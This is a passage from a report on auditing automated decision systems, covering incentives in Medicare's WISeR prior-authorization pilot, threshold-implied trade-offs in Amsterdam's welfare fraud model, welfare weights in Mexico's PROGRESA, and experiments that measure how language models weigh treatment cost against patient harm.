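
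Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to name every proxy and explain why it represents the underlying goal. They warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution presents a political choice about what to predict as a technical target, and an audit then gives that choice authority. The term doesn't imply that auditors intend to hide anything, since an honest auditor who only checks cost predictions against actual costs can still approve a programme that passes over sicker patients.

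### Medicare's case for WISeR

WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted reviews, has a payment rule with a similar weakness. Its six vendors, one per pilot state, earn a share of the spending Medicare avoids when they refuse a request.

CMS, which runs Medicare, had a real problem with unnecessary treatment. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by providing more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of US health care spending, and another that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary treatment can also injure people. One study that CMS cites linked as many as 6,700 premature deaths to treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse. When CMS (2025) announced the pilot,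 Abe Sutton, director of the agency's Innovation Center, said that low-value services can cause physical harm and psychological stress.

Some evidence also suggested that requiring approval in advance need not hurt patients. Medicare already required it for repeated, scheduled, non-emergency ambulance rides. According to CMS, evaluators of that programme found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

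The intended goal, then, is fewer treatments that fail Medicare's coverage rules, without the loss of treatments that meet them. An auditor should also ask what else could have achieved it. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, found that skin substitutes, products for treating severe wounds, made up 83% of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent in 2024 on the services WISeR covers. Spending on them had grown mostly because the average price per service rose from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. In January 2026 CMS introduced a fixed national rate for these products, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90% without refusing any requests. WISeR's reviews could still catch unnecessary treatments at the lower price, but they would save much less money.

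### What one refusal earns

CMS sets out the payment for a refused request in its participant guide. As a formula it is

$$\text{payment} = B \times (1 - d) \times 0.25 \times q$$

*B* is the regional benchmark, normally the average that Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months when a patient received this treatment, adjusted to current prices. It excludes the patient's share of the bill. The discount *d* is the share of such claims that Medicare's regular contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS deducts it because Medicare would have saved that money anyway. The 0.25 is the vendor's share, which CMS's guide of May 2026 sets at 25% for every service and state. EFF put the share at up to 20% when it sued for records of the programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

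The last factor, *q*, is 1 for vendors that score at least 85% on quality (accuracy and timeliness), 0.95 for those between 60% and 84%, and 0.90 for those below 60%. EFF found the same penalty of only 5 to 10% in the records it obtained.

Suppose a doctor asks to implant a nerve stimulator and the vendor refuses. KFF puts the average Medicare payment for stimulator services at $17,200 in 2024, which can serve as the benchmark. CMS uses a 3% discount in its example. A vendor with a good quality score then receives $17,200 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 1 = $4,171.

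| What happens to the request | What the vendor earns |
|---|---|
| The vendor approves it | $0 |
| The vendor refuses it, nobody gets the refusal reversed, and the quality score is at least 85% | $4,171 |
| The same, with a quality score of 60–84% | $3,962 |
| The same, with a quality score below 60% | $3,754 |
| The vendor refuses it, then approves a resubmission made within 120 days | $0 |
| The vendor refuses it, and the doctor or patient wins an appeal after treatment | $0, and CMS takes back any payment already made |

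The vendor has to use these sums to cover the cost of all its reviews, including those that end in approval. If the doctor skips the request and treats the patient first, the vendor reviews the bill instead, and it also earns a share if it refuses payment. Medicare's regular contractors, by contrast, are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson notes, so they earn no bonus for a refusal.

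In at least three situations, the vendor's payment does not reflect whether the goal was met. If a vendor refuses a treatment that met the rules and the doctor gives up, the vendor earns as much as it would for stopping a useless operation. A refused patient may need another treatment that costs Medicare just as much, but the formula does not subtract that cost. Doctors may also stop proposing needless treatments because they expect a refusal, which saves Medicare money but earns the vendor nothing.

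### CMS's safeguards

CMS argues that the programme discourages wrongful refusals. It requires a clinician to review every refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that vendors bear the cost of each resubmission and can't collect multiple payments by repeatedly refusing the same request, which should give them a reason to decide correctly the first time. Vendors also lose the payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS audits their decisions against the coverage rules, and it can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the programme.

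The choice of treatments is another safeguard. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the pilot excludes emergency care, services provided only to hospital inpatients, and anything for which a delay would put patients at substantial risk. If waiting could still endanger a particular patient, the vendor must decide within two days.

These measures make a wrongful refusal less profitable, but mainly when someone contests it. Suppose a vendor wrongly refuses 100 requests for the stimulator, and doctors get 70 of the refusals reversed in time. The vendor earns nothing on those 70 and pays for the extra reviews. It earns $125,130 on the other 30, whereas it would have earned nothing by approving all 100.

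The quality penalty is too small to weaken this incentive much. A vendor with 1,000 paid refusals like the one above earns about $4.17 million at the full rate. If its score fell below 60%, another 112 paid refusals would make up the loss. The threat of losing all payment, or the contract, is a far stronger deterrent if vendors believe CMS would act on it.

Some of the rules are also weaker than their summaries suggest. CMS says a vendor receives only one payment per beneficiary for a given treatment, but its participant guide limits this to 120 days. After that, a request for the same treatment counts as new, and the vendor can be paid again for refusing it. The guide also describes exemptions for doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% of them approved, which spare careful doctors the paperwork. However, the vendor's own decisions determine who reaches 90%, and the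 vendor can't earn anything from a doctor who is exempt. CMS forbids vendors to require more than 90%, which reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

In its request for applications, CMS acknowledged that the programme could create "adverse incentives" and called the quality adjustment critical to minimising them. It also said it might track whether refused patients had more surgery, new prescriptions for pain medication, hospital stays or deaths. Those measures come much closer to what matters to patients than a count of refusals does. For now, though, the quality adjustment reflects accuracy and timeliness, and CMS says it may add other measures to the payment rule.

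None of this shows that a profit motive has led a vendor to refuse valid requests. An auditor can use the payment rule to decide where to look, but can learn what trade-off the vendor actually makes only from its decisions. The incentive could affect those decisions through staff targets, a scoring model's threshold, or a line about savings in a language model's instructions.

### The launch and the first refusals

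CMS announced WISeR in June 2025 and started it about six months later. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents about 1,000 pages of records on the programme that EFF obtained through its lawsuit. In them, Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, warned that it would launch with software that had not been fully tested. According to EFF, the company blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and too little time for full tests with doctors' offices. As a stopgap, it approved every request, which cost it money because it earns nothing from approvals. In April, it still hadn't finished developing or testing some features.

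CMS did put pressure on vendors. Hanson describes letters CMS sent to four of the six between January and March. Innovaccer's online portal, originally due on January 5, still wasn't working by the extended deadline of February 5. CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payments. It told Zyter, the Arizona vendor, that no decision letters had gone out to doctors or patients. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and hadn't affected the clinical reviews.

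EFF reports that two vendors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. In March CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether it was following the programme's guidance.

Those figures justify examining the refusals, but they can't show how many were wrong. Doctors in traditional Medicare had rarely needed advance approval, so many probably sent incomplete files at first. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* quotes Sutton as expecting some early difference from Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare run by private insurers. Georgetown CHIR reports that approval rates there often exceed 90%. CMS also lets vendors refuse a request because of technical errors. If the doctor never sends the missing page, the vendor can earn as much from that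 refusal as from one that stops a dangerous procedure.

Delays have hurt patients too. One request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Vendors aren't paid for requests they leave pending, so these delays look more like poor preparation than a pursuit of profit. Still, the payment rule gives vendors little reason to hurry, since lateness costs them money mainly through the small quality adjustment.

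### Fewer treatments, but not necessarily less waste

WISeR seems to have reduced the number of treatments. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study that Neprash and Barnett published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with other states over the first six months. Relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%.

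Neprash and Barnett also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. Use of those services didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the drop in the others. But the effect faded between the first and second quarters. Their data also included patients outside Medicare, so the figures don't measure the effect on Medicare patients alone.

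The most important limit is that Neprash and Barnett couldn't tell whether the treatments patients went without would have been wasteful. A 20% fall could consist entirely of useless procedures or include many that patients needed. Lower spending is a proxy for less waste, much as past spending was a proxy for need in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. An auditor who checked only whether spending had fallen would again be measuring the proxy instead of what it stands for.

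A better test would take a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, and give the files to clinicians who have no stake in the result and don't know what the vendor decided. If 10 of every 100 stimulator refusals the vendor was paid for had met the coverage rules, the vendor would have earned $41,710 from those 10 mistakes. The auditor could report that figure alongside the error rate to show how much money the vendor would lose by correcting its mistakes.

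CMS could have required much of this before launch. It had years of Medicare claims for the same treatments. Clinicians could have judged a sample of the medical files behind those claims, and each vendor could have run its system, with its own reviewers, on the same files. CMS would then have known roughly how many valid requests each vendor refused, and how much the vendor would have earned from those refusals under the payment formula. The files would have been tidier than real requests from hurried doctors' offices, so the test would probably have missed some paperwork problems, but it would have shown if a vendor's software wasn't ready to run.

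### The dispute in Congress

WISeR was still running in November 2026, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. The office also concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain Medicare claims to the companies, as Hanson reports.

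Democrats used the finding to force a vote on repeal, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking it up. In June, a House committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the programme in place. That law expires on December 11, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

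CMS has postponed two of the planned services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, but it has also considered much larger additions for later years. An internal planning document from June 2025, which EFF published, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport. When care is that urgent, a refusal that a doctor gets reversed after two weeks could do serious harm, even though the vendor would earn nothing from it.

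## Measuring how a scoring system weighs cost against welfare

CMS publishes the formula that pays WISeR's vendors, so anyone can work out how much a vendor earns from a refusal. Few organisations publish how much harm they will accept in return for a saving, and often nobody has decided. If a system acts on people who score above a threshold, an auditor can still use the threshold to work out how much harm the system implicitly accepts for a given saving.

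### What a threshold implies

Suppose an agency investigates benefit applications. Let *B* be the benefit of investigating an application that warrants it, and *H* the harm of investigating one that doesn't, each compared with leaving the application alone. If an application has probability *p* of warranting investigation, investigating it does more good than harm on average when

$$p \times B > (1-p) \times H$$

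At the threshold *t* the two sides are equal, so

$$\frac{H}{B} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 0.20 gives a ratio of 0.25, which means the agency treats a needless investigation as a quarter as bad as a warranted one is good, and would accept up to four needless investigations for each warranted one. Medical researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse, starting with the relative harms and calculating the threshold. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so a patient should have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2.

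*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule and points out that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. A developer who keeps that default has therefore made a choice about people's welfare, which is to give a needless investigation exactly as much weight as a warranted one.

The costs needn't be money; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. But multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the decisions unchanged, so a threshold shows only the ratio of harm to benefit. An agency that thinks investigations are a minor irritation and one that thinks they are traumatic could both choose a threshold of 0.20, if the second also thinks unlawful benefits do much more damage. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If stopping an unlawful payment saves €5,000,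 missing it doesn't cost another €5,000, and an auditor who counts both will double *B*.

Staff time has to come out of the benefit too. If each investigation costs *C*, whatever it finds, the formula becomes

$$\frac{H}{B} = \frac{t - C/B}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.20 and staff costs equal to a tenth of the benefit, the ratio drops from 0.25 to 0.125, so half of the apparent weight on applicants' harm was the cost of investigators. The ratio can also overstate that weight when an agency sets its threshold to match the number of cases its staff can handle. With more staff, the agency might have chosen a lower threshold, so *t*/(1 − *t*) is only an upper limit on the weight it gives to applicants' harm.

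Developers can also build the trade-off into the training by penalising the model more for missing a warranted case than for flagging a needless one. If the penalty is four times as large, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.2. An auditor who saw only that the threshold was 0.5 would conclude that the agency weighs the two errors equally, when it counts a needless investigation as a quarter as bad as a missed warranted case. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues for training the model to estimate probabilities and using a separate threshold to express the trade-off. Its main reason is that weighted training can make the scores less informative, and changing the threshold later can't repair that. Keeping the two separate also makes the trade-off much easier to audit.

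### Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56

Amsterdam's welfare pilot used a threshold of 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of the model by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Taken at face value, this threshold implies that a needless investigation counts 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, times as much as a warranted one, which would make Amsterdam quite protective of its applicants.

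However, the scores probably overstate the chance that a person warrants investigation, because positive cases were far more common in the model's training data than in ordinary practice. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

Elkan proved how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. The correction is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If *p* is the score, *b* the base rate in training and *b′* the base rate in use, the corrected probability *p′* satisfies

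$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

For Amsterdam, with training data that were half positive:

1. A score of 0.56 has odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27.
2. The training base rate of 50% has odds of 1, and a live base rate of 7% has odds of 0.07/0.93 = 0.075.
3. The corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, which is a probability of about 0.09.

An applicant who just reached the threshold would then have had a 9% chance of warranting investigation. The implied ratio falls from 1.27 to about 0.1, so a needless investigation counts about a tenth as much as a warranted one. To act only on applicants with a real probability of at least 0.56, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concluded from the pilot's results that the threshold was too low and flagged too many people.

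This illustration depends on assumptions that an auditor would have to check, including that the scores were calibrated on the training data, that the city hadn't already corrected them, and that 7% is a fair stand-in for the base rate. The 7% figure is the share of people caseworkers flagged. It could be too high, because the city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations of applications, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It could also be too low, because caseworkers must have missed some cases. The table shows how much the answer changes.

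| Positive share in training | Base rate in use | Real probability at a score of 0.56 | Implied *H*/*B* | Needless investigations accepted per warranted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (no correction) | 0.56 | 1.27 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 7% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 60% | 7% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 25 |

The 3% in the last row comes from Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. It told the city in 2022 that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using the algorithm was therefore "disproportionate". That figure is probably too low for this calculation, because applications "worth investigating" also include those with honest mistakes. Still, the council recognized without doing the calculation that a low base rate means many needless investigations.

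The assumption most likely to fail is that patterns within each class stay the same, which Elkan's proof needs so that blameless people in the training data look like blameless people in the live population. Amsterdam's training cases were people whom somebody had already decided to investigate, so the blameless ones had probably looked suspicious for some reason. Ordinary applicants would look less suspicious and score lower, so fewer of them would reach 0.56 than the formula predicts, and the real probability at that threshold would be higher than 0.09. The city also reweighted its training cases by nationality to reduce bias. This would have shifted scores in different directions for different groups, so a score of 0.56 may have meant different probabilities for a Dutch and a Moroccan applicant.

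*H* is the average harm of a wrongful flag, not of a full needless investigation, because an employee checked each flag first. If that employee stopped half of the wrongful flags and none of the right ones, and the check itself harmed nobody, the harm of a full needless investigation would count as twice *H*, or about a fifth of the benefit of a warranted one. A full investigation can involve requests for bank records, a summons to city hall or an unannounced home visit, and it may delay benefit payments. The benefit, *B*, isn't only financial. The city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, because applicants who receive money unlawfully may have to repay it later.

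Staff costs could change the result completely. At a real probability of 0.09, if an investigation costs 5% of the benefit of a warranted one, the implied ratio drops from 0.10 to 0.04. If it costs more than about 9%, the ratio becomes negative. The threshold would then be too low even if the city ignored the harm to blameless applicants, because investigating people who just reach it would cost more than the expected benefit.

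An auditor can avoid most of these assumptions by looking at outcomes near the threshold. Before its pilot, Amsterdam had experts re-examine flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. Counting how many of those with scores between 0.56 and 0.60 warranted investigation would have given a direct estimate of the real probability. This narrow band is the right place to look because, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains, a model supports good decisions at a threshold if it puts cases on the correct side of it, even when its scores are badly wrong elsewhere. The sample has to be reasonably large. If 15 of 100 such applications warranted investigation, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 23%, and the implied ratio from 0.10 to 0.30.

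### Whose gains count for more

The threshold formula assigns the same harm to every needless investigation, but a delayed payment hurts an applicant with no savings much more than one with €5,000 in the bank. If the same investigation does twice as much harm to the poorer applicant and both face the same threshold, the rule gives her harm half the weight of an equal harm to the other applicant. This relative weight is called a welfare weight, which is how much a rule counts one person's gain or loss compared with an equal gain or loss for another.

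*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) develops a way to estimate welfare weights from a ranking. It applies the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997 on condition that they sent their children to school and went to the doctor. A poverty score determined which households qualified. Indigenous households ranked higher than similar non-indigenous households, which could have meant that the score gave their welfare more weight or that they gained more from the money.

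To separate the two explanations, Björkegren and colleagues describe the value of helping household *i* as

$$\text{value}_i = w_i \times \left( \sum_j b_j \, \Delta v_{ij} + a \right)$$

Here Δ*v*<sub>*ij*</sub> is how much the programme improves outcome *j* for that household, such as its spending on food and other goods or its children's health. The number *b*<sub>*j*</sub> is how important the outcome is, *a* is a fixed value for receiving the transfer at all, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the household's welfare weight. A household's priority depends on how much it gains and how much weight those gains receive.

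The method first estimates what each household gains, then searches for the weights that would make the observed ranking most likely. For example, suppose the transfer is worth 30 units to an indigenous household and 20 to another household. Let the other household's weight be 1 and the indigenous household's weight be *w*. If a rule ranks them equally, then *w* × 30 must equal 1 × 20, so *w* is two-thirds. A rule could even rank the indigenous household somewhat higher and still give it less weight.

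PROGRESA suited this method because its administrators had randomised when villages joined. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in 1998 and 186 in 2000. Comparing the two groups, Björkegren and colleagues found that the programme raised a typical eligible household's consumption by about 16% and reduced children's sick days, but had little effect on school attendance. Consumption rose considerably more in Indigenous households than in others.

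After accounting for these gains, the extra priority for indigenous households no longer looked like favouritism. The estimated weight on them was about 16% lower than on other households (the paper, which works in logarithms, reports 17.4%), with a 95% interval from about 4% to 20% lower. In a simulation that weighted every household equally, indigenous households ranked much higher than under the real score.

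The negative sign is less secure than that interval suggests. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the weight on indigenous households became positive, though still small. It was also positive when they used only which households qualified, rather than the full ranking. The safer conclusion, given in their abstract, is that the programme didn't give indigenous households a higher welfare weight, although the ranking alone would suggest that it did.

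The method can also compare rules. Mexico changed its poverty score in 2003, and the new score's implied weight on indigenous households was about 6% higher than on others, close to the preference of 429 Mexican residents whom Björkegren and colleagues surveyed in 2023. The new score also gave low-income households less extra weight than the old one had. An agency could run the same comparison on several draft rules before choosing one, as VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) recommends. The article, by the same researchers, calls the result a "value audit" and suggests civil society groups could run one on a proposed policy without the government's permission.

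Several of the method's limits matter for an audit:

- Outcomes that nobody measured count as worthless. Families might invest part of a transfer in ways that pay off years later, and if the designers had cared about that, the estimated weights would be wrong.
- Characteristics that the analyst leaves out can appear under another name. If officials discriminate by race and the analysis includes only income, the result may look like a preference about income.
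- Something must affect how much people gain without being a reason to favour them, or the method can't separate gains from weights. For PROGRESA, this was the detailed make-up of the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34.
- Somebody has to know what the programme does to people it would turn away. The experiment gave no direct evidence for the 14% of ranked households that were ineligible, so Björkegren and colleagues estimated their gains from those of eligible households. Results were similar without them.

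The method also assumes that helping each household costs about the same, which was true of PROGRESA but wouldn't be true of most medical treatments. The weights describe the rule and may not reflect what its designers intended. Officials who didn't know that indigenous households would gain more could have written the same score while intending to favour them. In that case the audit would show them that the rule doesn't do what they wanted.

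For a system that decides whom to investigate, the hardest requirement to meet is estimating gains and losses. An agency can't ethically send blameless people to an investigator just to measure how much it harms them. It could survey people it has already investigated, or compare how long their payments were delayed. This evidence would be weaker than a randomised trial, but it would at least show whether the harm falls mainly on people with no savings.

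### The objection to a single scale

Both methods express unlike things, such as a frightening home visit and a saved euro, in the same unit. *The Specification Trap* (2025) rejects this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, there is no right exchange rate between an applicant's privacy and public money.

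*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses a related idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" when they are very different in kind and neither is better, although the choice between them may matter a great deal. This differs from being equal in value. If two careers were equal, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, but for many people it doesn't. If a strict and a lenient threshold are on a par, the ratio of 0.25 implied by a threshold of 0.20 is precise only because the software requires a number.

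One reply is that governments already make such comparisons. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) gives two examples. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a "value of a statistical life", based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and Britain's National Health Service values treatments by the years of life they add, adjusted for the quality of those years. But the paper argues that these metrics are subject to the same impossibility theorems as an AI system would be. These theorems show that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy every one of a set of plausible ethical principles.

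Another reply is that people who refuse to name a weight still apply one. *Ethics2vec* (2025) accepts that health and economic well-being lack a common scale, but argues that anyone who endorses a system's decisions implicitly accepts that they are the best ones under some weighted sum of the criteria. This is partly right, since an official who approves a threshold of 0.20 has approved its consequences, whether or not she thinks the two values can be compared. But she may have thought that 0.15 and 0.25 were just as defensible, and the weight inferred from her choice gives no reason to prefer one threshold over the others.

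*The Specification Trap* considers a system that has already ruled out every option that is worse than another in all respects. Choosing among the rest requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or human judgment. The paper objects that asking people to judge every decision doesn't scale. This objection is fairly weak for a scoring system, because people can deliberate about the threshold once and apply the result to thousands of cases, although they have to recognise that there is something to deliberate about. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that neither AI agents nor older algorithms can identify when options lack a common measure. It considers holding this against AI alone a double standard, though the problem becomes more pressing as systems become more general and people supervise them less closely. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* concludes that developers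 should look for these choices during development so that the people affected can help resolve them, rather than make the choices for them.

An auditor can use an implied rate without settling the philosophical dispute. Suppose a city's benefit model has a real threshold of 0.09 and its model for checking business grants has one of 0.50. Relative to the benefit of a warranted check, the city counts a needless check on a company about ten times as much as one on a welfare applicant. There may be a good reason for this difference, but someone should be able to give it, and an auditor can ask for it without believing in one correct exchange rate.

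### Reporting harms without pricing them

The auditor can also leave the harms in their own units and report them at several thresholds. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* does something similar for a model for choosing heart patients to send directly for an invasive test. It reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%.

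Here is such a table for the 1,000 invented benefit applicants from the start of this report, assuming that each warranted investigation saves €4,000 and every investigation costs €300 in staff time.

| Threshold | Needless investigations | Warranted cases missed | Net saving | Needless investigations per €10,000 saved | Needless investigations per extra €10,000, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
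| 0.50 | 20 | 70 | €105,000 | 1.9 | – |
| 0.20 | 90 | 40 | €195,000 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 315 | 15 | €220,000 | 14 | 90 |
| Investigate everyone | 900 | 0 | €100,000 | 90 | No extra saving |

The last column is the most useful for choosing a threshold. Moving from 0.20 to 0.05 saves another €25,000 but puts 225 more blameless people through an investigation, or 90 for each extra €10,000. The average at 0.05 is 14 needless investigations per €10,000, which could make this threshold look acceptable. Investigating everyone is worse than 0.05 on both money and needless investigations, so the only reason to choose it would be to catch every case.

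A council can choose a row without first putting a price on sparing someone an investigation, but its choice implies a range for that price. Choosing 0.20 over 0.05 means giving up €25,000 to spare 225 people, which implies that sparing each person is worth at least €111. Choosing 0.20 over 0.50 means declining to give up €90,000 to spare another 70, which implies a value of at most €1,286 each. Council members who disagree about whether sparing someone is worth €200 or €1,000 can therefore still agree on 0.20.

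Doctors have a more formal version of this called decision curve analysis, which calculates a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

True positives are the cases on which the system acts correctly, and *n* is the total number of people. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that the user has to supply only a range of reasonable thresholds, but the method needs simplifying assumptions. A model should do better than both acting on everyone and acting on no one. At a threshold of 0.20, the invented benefit model has a net benefit of 0.0375, against 0 for investigating no one and −0.125 for investigating everyone. Real models sometimes do worse than these alternatives. The guide cites a prostate biopsy model that had a lower net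 benefit than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

Someone still has to decide which harms go in the table. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) proposes that experts and stakeholders choose how to measure what people gain or lose from a decision, and acknowledges that this choice also depends on values. A ten-minute phone call counts the same as an unannounced home visit in a tally of needless investigations. The table could also include days of delayed payment, which measure a different harm, with separate rows for applicants who have no savings. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council would have been an obvious group to ask. Its members had persuaded the city to drop some variables from the model, including age, before they stopped cooperating with the project.

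## Measuring how a language model weighs cost against welfare

Amsterdam's threshold was a number that anyone with access to the model could look up. A language model that reviews treatment requests has no such number. Its instructions may list the coverage criteria, but they rarely specify how strong the evidence must be, or whether a high price should make the system stricter. An auditor has to infer this from the system's decisions, which takes an experiment:

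1. Write realistic case files in the format the system will receive. Most should be borderline, because the system will probably approve a request that plainly meets every criterion, whatever it costs.
2. Copy each file and change one thing, such as the money at stake, the severity of the harm, who suffers it, or a line in the system's instructions.
3. Run each copy several times, with the exact model, instructions and settings planned for launch.
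4. Find the point at which the decision flips.

### An invented test of treatment approvals

Suppose an auditor writes files for 100 patients and makes 15 copies of each. The copies differ only in the price of the treatment and in how long, according to the doctor's notes, the patient would be in severe pain without it. The system decides on each copy three times, for a total of 4,500 decisions. The table shows the share of requests the system refuses.

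| Severe pain if refused | $2,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | Price at which half are refused | Implied rate per month of pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 months | 5% | 20% | 50% | 85% | 95% | $10,000 | $3,333 |
| 12 months | 1% | 4% | 10% | 30% | 70% | $30,000 | $2,500 |

Linear interpolation between neighbouring columns gives the flip price. In the top row, refusals rise from 20% at $2,000 to 65% at $5,000, so they cross 50% at about $4,000. Dividing the flip price by the months of pain gives the implied trade-off rate. This system will spend about $4,000 to spare a patient one month of pain, but only $2,500 a month when the pain would last a year.

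If the coverage rules don't mention price, the model shouldn't trade welfare against cost at any rate. Its refusals should be the same at every price. If they differ, the auditor has found that its decisions depend on a fact the rules exclude.

The same design can measure how much weight the system gives to different patients' welfare. If the flip price for three months of pain is $10,000 for patients aged 40 and $7,000 for otherwise identical patients aged 80, the system gives the older patients' pain 0.7 times the weight it gives the younger patients' pain.

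The number of patients matters more than the number of runs. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 50 clinical dilemmas, ten times each. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. Extra runs of the same file therefore add little information, and the invented study above has an effective sample of about 100 per cell, not 300. At that size, the 95% interval around a refusal rate of 50% runs from about 40% to 60%. For three months of pain, the flip price could then be anywhere from about $8,750 to $12,200, so the difference between the top two rows could be chance.

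An auditor also needs to know how often decisions change when nothing relevant in the case has changed, or they could mistake noise for an effect of price. When Chandak and colleagues reran the original cases on three models, 3% of decisions flipped. Rewording the cases flipped fewer than 9%, while reversing the ethical considerations in them flipped 23%.

The consistency is itself a concern. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians chose the same option. Patients with different doctors would get different advice in such cases, but an insurer that uses one model would decide nearly all of them the same way.

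### Separating the estimate from the priority

A system might refuse expensive treatments because its instructions or training favour saving money, or because the model treats a high price as a sign that a treatment is experimental and so less likely to meet the criteria. These causes need different remedies, but they produce the same refusal rates.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested a model on 1,248 descriptions of emergency triage cases. For each case, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate session, asked only for a decision. They then looked for the probability at which the model's decisions switched from no to yes. Like a scoring system's threshold, that probability implies how heavily the model weighs one kind of error against the other. A model that switches at 1/11, for example,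 behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as a needless referral.

The method helps explain why ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies in an earlier published test while sending about 10% of other patients to hospital needlessly. Yamin and colleagues could not rerun the service, so they tested several models, including GPT-5-mini, which the service reportedly used. All of them ranked patients well. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, they assigned the real emergency the higher probability of being one 95% to 99% of the time. When the instructions gave a missed emergency five or ten times the weight of a needless referral, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%.

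However, needless referrals didn't increase, as they would have if the model had only lowered its threshold. Some of the original failures must therefore have come from decisions that didn't fit the model's own probabilities. The sample of 64 emergencies was also narrow, amounting to about four distinct patients, because each description came in 16 versions.

The default ratio varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning a user selected. An insurer that turns down the reasoning setting to save money may also change how the system trades missed care against needless care. Stating a ratio in the instructions helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. Claude models' ratios moved in the requested direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini's ratio barely moved with minimal reasoning. An auditor can check whether a model applies the stated ratio by comparing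 it with the one recovered from the model's decisions.

### One paragraph about profit

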